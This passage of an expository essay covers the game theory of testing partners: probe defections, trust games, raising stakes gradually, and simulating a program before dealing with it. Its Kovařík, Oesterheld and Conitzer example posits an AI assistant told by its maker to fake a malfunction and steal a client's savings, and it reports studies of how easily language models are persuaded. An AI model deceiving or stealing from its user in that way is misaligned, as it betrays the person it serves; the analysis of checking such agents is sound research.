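This can make it worthwhile to risk the first relationship. Suppose the agent will deal with ten partners in turn, all of the same unknown type, and gives each relationship equal weight. If it defects against the first partner and finds that the type is grim, it loses 8 once and cooperates with the other nine. If the type cooperates unconditionally, the agent gains 10 from each of the ten. The test is now worthwhile if p exceeds 8/108, or about 0.07. If the partners are a mixture, however, each test mainly teaches the agent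 how common each type is, so it still has to decide how to treat each new partner with a p between 0 and 1.

Their algorithm learns from partners whose moves depend only on the last few rounds. With a memory of three rounds there are 64 possible histories, and the learner has to find out how the partner responds to each. Until it has seen the response to a history, it assumes the partner will do whatever suits the learner best. This optimism leads the learner to seek out unfamiliar histories until it knows enough to settle on a strategy or can no longer reach the ones it has not seen.

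They tested it on two partners with a three-round memory. The strict one cooperates only if the learner has cooperated in all three rounds, and the lenient one cooperates if the learner has done so at least once. Against the lenient partner, the learner needed about ten rounds to discover a cycle of two defections and one cooperation, which earns 4, 4 and 3. Against the strict partner, it needed about 55 rounds to learn that it should always cooperate. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would benefit little from learning this so late, because the rounds after round 55 carry only 0.3 per cent of the weight it gives to the game. If its list of candidates had included the strict partner, it could have cooperated three times in a row and watched what the partner did next.

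In repeated encounters, the learner uses its first 20 rounds with each new partner to build a rough model of it. It compares that model with those it has stored from earlier partners, adds what it knows from the closest match, and plays 80 more rounds. Before storing the result, it checks whether the match still holds. Chakraborty and Stone ran this for 20 encounters, each with a partner drawn at random from the strict one, the lenient one and two learning algorithms that adjust gradually to their opponents. The learner earned more on average than any of those four strategies did in its place, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in the game of chicken. Chakraborty and Stone chose the split between 20 and 80 rounds by trying different values, and left calculating how much exploration is enough to future work.

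The experiments did not include partners playing grim trigger, and the learner would probably have done badly against them. It begins each encounter as if it knew nothing, and its optimism leads it to expect cooperation whatever it does, so it defects. This would provoke each new grim partner into defecting permanently before the learner could recognise it. To avoid this, the learner would have to use what it knows about the population from the first move.

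### Looking for a partner to trust

An agent can also face the opposite problem, a partner who begins by defecting. The partner may be a permanent defector, or a copier, who defects first and then always repeats the agent's last move. If the agent keeps defecting, either type of partner will too, and the agent earns 2 in every round, which is worth 20. The agent can find out which type it faces only by cooperating, and it has to cooperate twice in a row to be sure that it is cooperating when the copier first does.

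Suppose the agent cooperates in the first two rounds and continues only if the partner cooperates in the second. With a copier, it earns 1 and then 3 for ever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. With a permanent defector, it earns 1 twice and then 2 for ever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 20 = 18.1. If q is the probability of a copier, the test beats permanent defection when

28q + 18.1(1 − q) > 20

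and so when q exceeds 1.9/9.9, or about 0.19. Here the result does guide a decision, because the agent goes on cooperating with one partner and stops with the other.

A more cautious version has a lower threshold. The agent cooperates once, defects in the second round while watching the reply, and makes amends by cooperating in the third if the partner cooperated in the second. This loses only 1 against a permanent defector and earns 27.28 with a copier, so it is worthwhile once q, the probability that the partner is a copier, exceeds about 0.12. But it answers the partner's first cooperative move with a defection, which a real partner might forgive less readily than a copier does. When q exceeds about 0.56, cooperating twice earns more.

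The first test is meant to find a partner to exploit, and the second to find one to trust. The discounted totals show that the two tests also affect the partner very differently.

| Partner | Agent with test | Agent without | Partner with test | Partner without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unconditional cooperator | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| grim trigger | 22 | 30 | 19 | 30 |
| copier | 28 | 20 | 31 | 20 |
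| permanent defector | 18.1 | 20 | 23.8 | 20 |

Defecting as a test harms both kinds of partner, and the unconditional cooperator loses twice as much as the agent gains. Cooperating as a test benefits both kinds, even the permanent defector, so a partner has little reason to resent it.

The two thresholds also respond differently to the length of the relationship.

| Discount factor | Chance of an unconditional cooperator needed to defect | Chance of a copier needed to cooperate |
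|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0 | never worthwhile |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

A grim partner punishes a test defection in every later round, so as the relationship gets longer, the loss from the test grows about as fast as the possible gain, and the threshold approaches one half. The loss from cooperating with a permanent defector stops after two rounds, however long the game lasts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 2 per cent chance that the partner is a copier is enough to make cooperating as a test worthwhile.

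The second calculation also applies to an agent that has made a test defection, defected again and been punished. A grim partner will now defect forever, like the permanent defector, while a tit-for-tat partner will defect once more and then copy the agent, like the copier. The agent should therefore try to restore cooperation if it now thinks the chance that its partner plays tit for tat is above 0.19.

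### Partners who are not on the list

An agent will not try to restore cooperation if it considers no forgiving partners. Suppose it considers only the unconditional cooperator and grim trigger, but the partner plays tit for tat. The agent defects twice, and the partner's defection in the second round rules out the unconditional cooperator. Bayes' rule now makes the agent certain that it faces a grim player, so it defects forever. Tit for tat keeps defecting in response, as a grim player would. The agent's predictions are therefore right in every round, and it never discovers that two cooperative moves would have restored a payoff of 3.

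*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) studies agents that plan with a list of hypothesised types. It analyses when their beliefs converge to the true distribution of types and gives examples where they do not. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) summarises one of the 2015 paper's results. If the agent multiplies together the probabilities of everything it has observed, as in the usual form of Bayes' rule, then under certain conditions its predictions eventually become correct, but it may still not learn the true distribution of types. Correct predictions are enough for an agent that only needs to know what will happen if it carries on as before, but not for one deciding whether to try something new.

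*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* also found in experiments that an agent's starting beliefs can affect its long-term earnings, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead it plans. The first calculation shows how this can happen. An agent that starts with p at 0.40 never defects, so it never receives evidence that could change its mind, while one that starts at 0.50 defects immediately and learns the truth. Planning depth matters because the punishment for defecting comes in later rounds. If the agent counted only the next three rounds, without discounting, the threshold for defecting would fall from 0.44 to 0.25, and if it counted only the next round, it would always defect.

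An agent with a wrong list of types can still complete its task, and the same work sets out how closely the hypothesised types must resemble the true ones for this to happen. Albrecht and Stone describe experiments by Barrett and colleagues in which an agent playing a pursuit game on a grid performed well without the true types on its list, as long as the list included sufficiently similar ones. Grim trigger and tit for tat are also similar, since they behave identically until someone defects and then cooperates again. Differences between two types matter only in the situations that the agent's choice depends on.

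An agent can also check its list of hypothesised types as it plays. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* proposes an automated statistical analysis of whether those types are true. This kind of analysis can expose a partner who acts in ways that no type on the list predicts. It would not catch the error of the agent that mistakes tit for tat for grim trigger, because the partner's moves match the agent's predictions exactly. The agent could discover its error only by cooperating, which it sees no reason to do if it is certain that its partner is playing grim trigger.

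### How far to rely on a belief

Li and colleagues measure what an agent can lose by trusting its beliefs too much or too little. They define risk as how far the agent may fall short of the best possible payoff if its belief is wrong in the worst way. They define missed opportunity as the shortfall when the belief is right but the agent does not make full use of it.

They illustrate the trade-off with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The safe strategy is to toss a coin, which yields 0 on average against anybody. If the first player believes that the other always chooses heads, the exploiting strategy is to choose heads as well. Suppose the player follows the exploiting strategy with probability λ and the safe one otherwise:

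missed opportunity = 1 − λ

risk = 1 + λ

A player who trusts the belief completely misses nothing but risks 2, by losing 1 where a win of 1 was possible. A player who ignores it misses 1 and risks 1. Li and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, since any player who misses at most 1 − λ must risk at least 1 + λ. For more general games, they give an upper limit on the risk. This limit grows with the distance between the candidate strategies, so relying on a belief is more dangerous when the candidates require very different responses.

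These worst-case figures don't account for how likely the error is, which suits an agent that has no good estimate of its own reliability. The safe strategy may also be less attractive than it sounds. Permanent defection guarantees at least 2 in every round, but it rules out the 3 per round that the agent could have earned by cooperating with a copier or a grim player.

An agent can also learn from moves it would be content to make anyway. Some earlier poker programs gathered data by playing many hands at random, except that they never folded. Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that the losses from this random play would almost certainly outweigh the later gains unless the match were extremely long. Their program starts with an equilibrium strategy, one from a set in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.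 It observes its opponents as it plays, then switches to exploiting them after a fixed number of hands. In a simplified three-player poker game, it significantly outperformed every other agent, including those that played exact equilibrium strategies throughout.

Ordinary poker hands put opponents in many different situations, so an observer learns a good deal without testing them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is a safe equilibrium strategy, but an agent that always defects can never distinguish a partner that copies its moves from one that always defects. To tell them apart, it has to risk cooperating.

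*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) adds a further check before the agent acts on its model of the opponent. An older method computes a response to an opponent assumed to follow the model only with some fixed probability. The newer agent builds a deliberately conservative model as evidence accumulates, computes a response to it, and certifies that response before playing it. Earlier methods of learning about opponents exposed the agent to whatever losses its model implied.

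Even an accurate model of an opponent may not be worth having. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, trained agents to compete for food on small maps where they could see only their surroundings. Some agents had a model that predicted which piece of food the opponent was heading for. Where training succeeded, these agents got 95 to 99.9 per cent of an equal share against the opponent they had trained with. Agents without the model got 77 to 88 per cent on the map with scattered food. The model also helped against an unfamiliar opponent that was looking for food. Part of its benefit came from making training more stable. On the map where the food lay close together, agents kept their advantage when the researchers switched off the predictions after training.

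In well-trained agents, the advantage disappeared where the food lay close together. It also disappeared against an opponent that followed the learner around, since that opponent was not heading for any food. Similarly, a partner playing tit for tat always copies the agent's last move, so a model of the partner's goals is of little use unless the model also captures how the partner reacts.

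## Trusting with small stakes before large ones

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent could test its partner only by cooperating or defecting. In most real relationships, the agent can also choose how much to risk. The homeowner can hire the roofer to do a shed first, a bank can start with a small loan, and a manufacturer can order a hundred parts before ordering a million.

### The trust game

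Economists study such choices with the trust game, which *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) used to measure how far people rely on strangers. Two players each receive $10. The trustor may send any part of their $10 to the trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then decides how much to return. If the trustor sends all $10 and gets back half of the resulting $30, the trustor finishes with $15 and the trustee with $25. A trustee who cares only about money will return nothing, so a trustor who expects this sends nothing, and both go home with $10.

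The players were anonymous and met only once, so trustees had no reputation to protect and could not be punished. Even so, 30 of the 32 trustors sent money, and they sent $5.16 on average, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021).

A trustor breaks even if the trustee returns a third of the tripled amount. Berg and colleagues' trustors lost money on average, and Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that many later studies found the same. In a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin, however, trustees returned an average of 37 per cent, or about $1.12 for every dollar sent if the experimenter triples it. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) use this figure as their human baseline in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. Sending money to an unknown trustee is therefore close to a fair bet. A trustor would gain from knowing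 whether a particular trustee returns more or less than average, but in a single game finds out only after sending the money.

### What a suspicious person never finds out

Experience corrects misplaced trust but not misplaced suspicion. Someone who trusts a cheat soon learns of the mistake, but someone who turns away an honest person usually never does, because nobody sees what that person would have done.

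Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested the effect of this one-sided feedback in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). They showed 120 participants short videos of 56 people. For each person, participants decided whether to keep €7.50 or hand it over. If they handed it over, it grew to €30, and the person in the video either split it equally or kept it all. One group never learned what the people in the videos had decided. Another learned it only when they handed over the money, as in ordinary life, and a third learned it every time.

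In *The Trust Gap*, Dean reports that participants expected 52 per cent of the people in the videos to share, but 80 per cent did. Those who received feedback every time later raised their estimate to 71 per cent and handed over the money 70.1 per cent of the time. The other two groups did not correct their estimates. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues later wrote in *Trust as a personal resource* that full feedback eliminated the bias, but an estimate of 71 per cent is still nine points too low.

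Feedback after trusting had surprisingly little effect, since those participants must have seen many people share. Perhaps they credited their own skill in choosing whom to trust and kept thinking badly of everyone they had turned down.

Handing over the money pays on average if more than half of people share. At the true rate of 80 per cent, handing it over was worth an average of €12, which was €4.50 more than keeping it.

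Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes another explanation for this suspicion, that people underestimate others' trustworthiness to avoid serious mistakes. If they were only giving cautious answers, paying them for accuracy should have made their estimates more accurate, but in *Why So Cynical?* it did not. Both explanations could be true, since one-sided feedback could preserve a belief that began as caution.

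A person who plans ahead can escape the trap by trusting someone partly to learn how often strangers share. Suppose they think there is a 40 per cent chance that four strangers in five would share the €30, and a 60 per cent chance that only one in five would. They expect 44 per cent to share, so handing over the money once loses €0.90 on average. But if the first stranger shares, the expected rate for the next one rises to 64 per cent, and trusting becomes worthwhile. If they will meet only one more stranger after the first, the expected gain from this is also €0.90, which just offsets the initial expected loss. If they will meet two or more, they do better on average by trusting the first.

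People trust more than their beliefs justify. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two studies in which participants could keep $5 or hand it to a partner, who received $20 and could return half. On average, participants put the chance of getting money back at 45 per cent in one study and 59 per cent in the other, but they wanted a 62 or 75 per cent chance of winning before they would accept an equivalent lottery. Based on their answers, only 30 per cent should have trusted the partner, but 64 and 56 per cent did. Dunning and colleagues attribute the difference to a social norm: people feel that refusing would insult the partner. Following this norm also gives people evidence about strangers that they would not have sought based on their beliefs alone.

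Language models don't necessarily share human expectations. Yan and colleagues showed each of 20 models the results of five trust games and asked what share the next trustee would return. They generated five new results from the answer, showed these to the model, and repeated this 30 times, so that the answers drifted towards the model's prior belief. GPT-4.1's belief came closest to the human data, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected trustees to return less than the human average. That average is only four percentage points above the break-even point of one third, so even slight pessimism can keep an agent from sending money and learning more.

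### Raising the stakes

Testing a partner with a smaller task reduces the expected loss from the test. In the delegation example, handing a full task to a partner with a 0.6 chance of being reliable loses 2 on average. A task a tenth of the size loses 0.2 on average, and it shows equally well whether the partner is reliable, provided the partner treats small tasks like large ones. With one full task to follow, the expected total is 5.8 if the test is small and 4 if the test is a full task.

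*Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) applies this reasoning to firms looking for suppliers in developing countries. A buyer can place a trial order to find out whether a supplier can carry out a large project. The trial order mainly tests ability, which a supplier cannot easily fake.

Biologists have studied gradual trust as a way for cooperation to begin. In 1998, Roberts and Sherratt pointed out that most models let animals only cooperate or defect, whereas an animal can groom another for a minute or for an hour. When help can vary, an animal can also cheat more subtly, by always giving slightly less than its partner. An animal following their strategy, "raise the stakes", gives little at a first meeting and then gives more if its partner matches it. They showed that this strategy could spread among non-altruists and that other strategies could not exploit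 it effectively. Unfamiliar vampire bats behave similarly, grooming each other more and more before they start to share food.

*The development of cooperative relationships* reports an experiment on whether people start with small stakes and then raise them. Subjects chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each gift. Gifts grew over successive rounds, both when the partner was free to choose and when the partner was a stooge who always gave the same amount as the subject. Subjects also adjusted their gifts closely when their partners' gifts changed. But the stooge never took advantage of a large gift, so that part of the experiment could not show how well the strategy protects against someone waiting to do so.

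### Behaving well in order to cheat later

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other agent can become credible only by behaving reliably, so even one with bad motives has a reason to do so until exploiting its reputation becomes worthwhile.

Suppose every unreliable partner in the delegation example is an opportunist who completes the small task and then cheats on the full one. The agent earns 11 with a reliable partner and loses 19 with an opportunist. Starting small now loses 1 on average, compared with a gain of 5.8 when unreliable partners revealed themselves on the small task, so the agent would do better to work alone.

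The same problem affects the separate trial, which a reliable partner passes with probability 0.9. Let q be the probability that an unreliable partner passes it. If the agent delegates after a pass and works alone after a failure, the trial is worth

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × q × 20 = 5.4 − 8q

Running the trial lowers the agent's payoff by 1, so it is worthwhile only if q is below 0.55 (it has been 0.3 so far). At 0.675 the trial's information has no value, because a pass raises the agent's belief only to the break-even point of two-thirds.

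Having more work to delegate helps only a little. If the agent makes a single decision after the trial that covers ten tasks instead of one, the limit on q rises from 0.55 to about 0.66. The limit cannot rise above 0.675, however many tasks there are.

Some unreliable partners can imitate reliable ones better than others. A dishonest roofer with good skills can pass a trial whenever he chooses to, but a clumsy one can't. If a share m of unreliable partners are skilled imitators who always pass, and the rest still pass 30 per cent of the time, then q is 0.3 + 0.7m. The trial is worth running while m is below about 0.36, which means that more than about 64 per cent of unreliable partners are merely incompetent.

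Being observed can also improve people's behaviour. Dunning and colleagues report that trustees honoured trust less often when the trustor's decision was completely private, although the privacy did not reduce trust itself. A public test may therefore overstate how well someone will behave in private.

Trustors take some account of whether a person had a strategic reason to be generous. In an experiment described in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, trustees first decided whether to share money with someone who had no say in the matter. Some of them knew that a trust game would follow, which gave them such a reason. Trustors trusted generous people more in every condition, and they had the least trust in people who had been stingy despite knowing about the trust game. When everyone has a motive to pass a test, passing is weak evidence of trustworthiness, but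 failing is more informative because the person ignored an obvious reason to behave well.

### How fast the stakes can rise

A single small test followed by a large task gives an opportunist every reason to wait. The agent can make waiting less attractive by raising the stakes slowly. Suppose an opportunist can cheat only once, because the agent then ends the relationship, and that he gains B for each unit of the stake. He earns nothing in honest rounds and discounts the future by a factor d per round. If the stake is s now and s′ in the next round, cheating now is worth Bs and waiting one round is worth dBs′. He prefers to cheat now if

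s′ ÷ s < 1 ÷ d

With d = 0.9, the limit is 1.11, or about 11 per cent growth per round. If growth stays below this limit in every round, each delay makes him worse off, so he cheats at once, when the stake is smallest. The size of B doesn't matter because it multiplies both sides.

The table shows what an opportunist with d = 0.9 does when the agent starts at a tenth of the full stake.

| How the stake rises | Full stake reached in | Opportunist cheats in | Stake at that point |
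|---|---|---|---|
| straight to the full stake | round 2 | round 2 | 100% |
| by a tenth of the full stake each round | round 10 | round 9 or 10 | 90% or 100% |
| by 20 per cent each round | round 14 | round 14 | 100% |
| by 10 per cent each round | round 26 | round 1 | 10% |

If the stake rises by 20 per cent a round, an opportunist still waits for the full stake before betraying trust, even though the increase looks cautious. Equal steps do no better at first, because a step of one-tenth of the maximum doubles the stake in the second round. The step falls below 11 per cent of the current stake only when the stake is at or near its maximum.

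The calculation assumes that the opportunist knows the schedule and that the agent knows how patient the opportunist is. A more patient opportunist requires much slower growth. With d = 0.99, the stake can grow by only about 1 per cent per round, so it takes roughly 230 rounds to rise from a tenth of its full size to the full amount. The calculation also assumes that the gain from cheating is proportional to the stake. If small thefts are hardly worth the trouble, the opportunist will wait for larger ones even when growth is slow.

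Honest work may also pay him. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, model a partner who earns as much as the agent in each honest round. Let x be his gain from cheating, measured in honest rounds at the same stake. The limit on growth becomes

s′ ÷ s < (1 − 1/x) ÷ d

With d = 0.9, a partner whose x is 10 or less gains nothing by cheating, because honest work at a steady stake is worth ten rounds' pay. The limit is 10 per cent if x is 100, 5.6 per cent if x is 20, and 1 per cent if x is 11. The partners with the most to gain from cheating are therefore the easiest to expose early. A partner who is only slightly tempted will keep behaving well unless the stakes rise very slowly.

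If honest work instead costs him something, the minus sign becomes a plus and the agent can raise the stakes faster. With x = 10 and a cost equal to one honest round's pay, the limit is 22 per cent.

Raising the stakes slowly gives up much of the gain from working with a reliable partner. Suppose the agent also discounts by 0.9 and each full task earns it 10. A reliable partner is worth 100 to the agent if they start with full tasks, but only about 29 if they start at a tenth of that and raise the stake by 10 per cent a round. With a 0.6 chance that the partner is reliable and a loss of 20 from cheating on a full task, starting at full stakes is worth 52 on average and the slow schedule about 17. If the loss is 300, starting at full stakes loses 60 on average, while the slow schedule is still worth about 6. Raising the stakes slowly therefore makes sense when one betrayal could outweigh the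 gains from many honest rounds.

The agent must also stick to the schedule after it has learned whether its partner is reliable. At 10 per cent growth, every opportunist with d = 0.9 cheats in the first round, so a partner who behaves well in that round must be reliable. The agent would then like to jump straight to full stakes. But an opportunist who foresees the jump will also behave well in the first round, so good behaviour in that round will no longer show that a partner is reliable.

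In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners who are unsure of each other jointly set the stakes. Under the most efficient arrangements, the stakes generally start small and grow, and bad partners reveal themselves quickly. Good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic both are at the start.

Hua and Watson require instead that the agent never gain by skipping ahead in the schedule or by stalling. The stakes still start small and rise gradually, but bad partners reveal themselves over a longer period. Those with the most to gain from cheating do so first, at low stakes, and the less tempted follow as the stakes rise. Once every bad partner has cheated, the agent moves to full stakes. Cooperation works this way however rare good partners are, whereas an agent that could choose only between full trust and none could not start if good partners were too rare.

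Exposing opportunists early is not always best, since they do honest work while they wait. In the delegation example, an opportunist who completes three full tasks and ruins the fourth leaves the agent 10 ahead, ignoring discounting. Hua and Watson find that the agent does best by exposing bad partners at the start if it would lose more from a betrayal than even the most tempted of them would gain. If it would lose less than the least tempted would gain, it does best when all the bad partners behave well until the stakes are near their maximum. This result leaves aside whether the agent could resist changing the schedule later.

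### What people choose in the laboratory

In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) tested whether people choose to start with small stakes and whether doing so helps them. Pairs of strangers played the prisoner's dilemma twice, with 10 tokens per player split between the two games. In each game, a player either kept that game's tokens or gave the partner three times as many. For example, if the first game had 4 tokens, a player could keep 4 or give 12, and then keep 6 or give 18 in the second. Two players who always gave would earn 30 tokens each, and two who always kept would earn 10 each.

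In 1,100 pairings, a computer divided the stakes between the two games at random. In 440 others, both players proposed a division and the computer picked one of the proposals. Either way, pairs earned the most when a little over a third of the stakes were in the first game.

People moved towards this division slowly. In the first six of 20 rounds, 61 per cent of participants put more of the stakes into the first game on average, and 36 per cent put more into the second. In the last six rounds, 36 per cent put more into the first game and 54 per cent put more into the second. A separate group that played 40 rounds moved further in the same direction.

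In an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, pairs who chose their own stakes earned 10.2 per cent more over the last ten rounds than pairs with random stakes. They still earned more in those rounds when the researchers compared games with the same division of stakes. This suggests that people reveal something about themselves by proposing to start small, such as an intention to cooperate. Over all 20 rounds, the advantage was 4.5 per cent, which was not significant on the strictest of three tests. The 440 pairings came from only two sessions.

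The best division nearly doubled the stakes from one game to the next, far more than the 11 per cent increase in the earlier calculation. With only two games, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the second, however slowly the stakes grow. Andreoni and colleagues instead expect small first stakes to help by encouraging players to cooperate in the first game, including some who are imitating more cooperative people. But if the first stakes are too small, players give up almost nothing by cooperating, and their cooperation stops being informative.

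Their measure also adds the two players' earnings together, so it includes whatever a cheat gains. The experiment is good evidence that pairs do better by starting small, but much weaker evidence that starting small protects the player who trusts. Hua and Watson cite another experiment, by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2019), in which the game had no fixed end. People who knew little about each other also built trust in that experiment when they could begin with low stakes and raise them.

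### Tests that impose a cost on the partner

Starting small limits what the agent can lose in the test. In 1977, the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that a good test should burden the partner. An animal learns little about a mate or ally by offering it a benefit, because any partner will accept one. It learns more by imposing on the partner, since only one that values the bond will put up with it.

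An imposition separates committed partners from uncommitted ones if only the committed value the relationship enough to tolerate it. A swindler may pass such a test easily. In Hua and Watson's model, a bad partner can do everything a good one can and also has a more profitable way to end the relationship. Being trusted is worth at least as much to him as to a good partner, so he will tolerate any imposition that a good partner would. Zahavi's test can expose indifference, but it exposes dishonesty only if honest partners get something from the relationship that cheats don't, such as companionship or the survival of shared offspring.

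Human partners may also resent being tested. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite evidence that people feel hurt and angry when others do not trust them, and give the example of someone who comes out of the shower to find their partner reading their phone messages. A small first stake need not offend them in the same way. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, people cooperated more when a player had chosen to start small than when a computer had set the same stakes.

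Friendly conversation avoids offence, but an untrustworthy partner gives up almost nothing by taking part. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents running on the same model make small talk for three turns each. They then asked one agent how much it trusted the other, and measured how much it would invest with the other and how easily the other could change its mind. After the small talk, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 reported much more trust in their partners, while DeepSeek-V3's answers barely changed. All three models became easier to persuade, even though the arguments were the same.

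The models' stated trust had either little correlation or a strongly negative one with how they invested and responded to persuasion. They invested readily, but mainly when the stakes were low. An agent that wants to know how far such a model will rely on it would therefore learn little from asking, and could be misled by a small investment. The models, all older than the leading ones of late 2026, became less cautious before their partners had done anything that an untrustworthy agent would find hard to imitate.

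## Simulating another agent before dealing with it

Defecting once to test a grim partner can end cooperation with it for good. If the partner is a computer program, the agent may be able to run a copy and defect against that instead, so the real partner has no defection to punish. Simulation can still affect how the partner behaves, because whoever writes the program may expect the agent to check it.

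Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse this situation as a game. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, which an AI assistant from a company called Bobble could manage for her. An honest assistant would make a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble would split evenly. But Bobble may have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. As in the trust game, a partner who cares only about money will cheat, so Alice refuses and neither side earns anything. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in isolation and find out whether it will cooperate or steal.

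In the model, the simulation always shows exactly what the assistant will do. The assistant either doesn't know whether Alice has simulated it or knows but cannot act on it. After a simulation, Alice does whatever is best for her given what she has seen.

### How often to check and how often to cheat

In a smaller version of this game, the agent has the same stakes as in the delegation example. It gains 10 if the partner honours its trust, loses 20 if the partner betrays it, and gets 0 if it walks away. The agent can also give up 1 to see the partner's choice first, and then deal only if the partner honours its trust. The partner gets 5 for honouring trust, 10 for betraying it, and 0 if the agent walks away.

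If the agent always simulated, the partner would always be honest, and the agent could save 1 by trusting blindly. But if the agent always trusted blindly, the partner would always betray it. In the equilibrium that allows cooperation, both therefore choose at random. Let b be the probability that the partner betrays. The agent's expected payoffs are

trusting blindly: 10(1 − b) − 20b = 10 − 30b

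simulating first: 10(1 − b) − 1 = 9 − 10b

These are equal, at 8.5, when b is 1/20. If b were higher, the agent would never trust blindly, and if it were lower, the agent would never simulate.

Let s be the probability that the agent simulates, and suppose it trusts blindly the rest of the time. The partner gets 5 for honesty in either case. Betrayal succeeds only when the agent does not look, so it is worth 10(1 − s). The two are equal when s is 1/2. In general,

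chance of betrayal = cost of simulating ÷ agent's loss from betrayal

chance of simulating = 1 − (partner's gain from honesty ÷ partner's gain from betrayal)

For Alice and Bobble, these formulas give a betrayal rate of 7/100 and a simulation rate of 1 − 25/150, or 5/6. Alice expects to gain 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 thousand dollars, and Bobble expects 25 thousand. All four numbers match those of Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer.

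In the smaller game, the agent earns 1.5 less than the 10 it would earn from a partner it knew to be honest. Running simulations accounts for 0.5 of this shortfall, business lost when a simulation exposes a betrayal for 0.25, and undetected betrayals for 0.75.

Each player's behaviour depends on the other's stakes. If the partner gained 50 from betrayal instead of 10, the agent would simulate 90 per cent of the time, but the partner would still betray in one case out of 20. If the agent lost 200 from betrayal instead of 20, the partner would betray in only one case out of 200, because the agent would be much more willing to check. The agent's expected payoff would rise to 8.95.

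The table shows what happens as the price of simulation falls.

| Cost of simulating | Chance of betrayal (%) | Chance of simulating (%) | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 9.85 | 5 |

Betrayal becomes rarer as the cost of simulation falls, but it doesn't disappear while simulation has any cost. If the partner were certain to be honest, the agent would have no reason to simulate it, and the partner would then betray. The agent doesn't simulate more often as the cost falls, because it has to simulate just often enough to offset the partner's temptation to betray, which hasn't changed. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation games in general follow this pattern, except at a limited number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly. In the smaller game, one such cost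 is 6⅔, above which simulation is too costly to support any cooperation.

In a second equilibrium, the agent expects betrayal and walks away without simulating its partner. At a price of 1, this is stable if the partner would betray at least 90 per cent of the time. At a price of 0.1, the figure is 99 per cent, so the agent would simulate if the chance of honesty were even slightly above 1 per cent. If someone paid the agent to simulate, it would always do so and the partner would always be honest. The theory does not establish which equilibrium real players would reach.

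### Deterrence

A 5 per cent chance of betrayal means a prior of 0.95 that the partner is reliable. In the delegation example, even a perfect test costing 1 only broke even at that prior. Simulation also only breaks even here, and Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever a player simulates sometimes but not always, the information is worth exactly what it costs.

If the partner's type were fixed, the agent could therefore give up the test and lose nothing. But if a partner who can choose knew there was no test, it would betray every time, and the agent would have to walk away with 0 instead of 8.5. Simulation reveals the partner's choice, but it is valuable here mainly because the prospect of being simulated deters the partner from betraying.

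Simulation deters dishonesty only if the partner knows about it. If the agent simulated the partner in secret, the partner would see no reason to be honest, and the agent would lose 1 from its payoff to learn that it should walk away.

The agent would do better still if it could make an irrevocable public promise to simulate its partner slightly more than half of the time. The partner would then always be honest, and the agent's expected payoff would be almost 9.5. The promise must be binding because every simulation would show the partner being honest, which would tempt the agent to skip the simulations.

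### Games in which simulation does harm

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's main positive result concerns games in which only a lack of trust in the partner prevents cooperation, meaning that both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the partner could first visibly commit to one action. Except in some games with tied payoffs, simulation always creates an equilibrium in these games that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

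In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who simulates the other would defect whatever the simulation showed. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers players who simulate their situation together, in simulations that can contain further simulations. It proves that this setup is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discounting, so players can cooperate for the same reasons as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

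In other games, simulation hurts someone. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulating player can benefit. Simulation can also hurt the player who simulates, even when simulating carries no penalty of its own. In one of the 2023 paper's examples, the partner has a move that is better for it whatever the other player does. Without simulation, the other player can count on that move and gets 2, while the partner gets 1. With simulation, the partner can choose its other move, knowing that the other player will see this and adapt. The partner then gets 2 and the other player gets 1.

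Easy simulation hurts both players when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two people could start a business that earns each of them 100, and the first person would protect the money with a password. Without simulation, the second person would not risk guessing the password, since a wrong guess leads to jail. But if the second person could easily simulate the first, they could find out the password and take the money. The first person foresees this and refuses to start the business.

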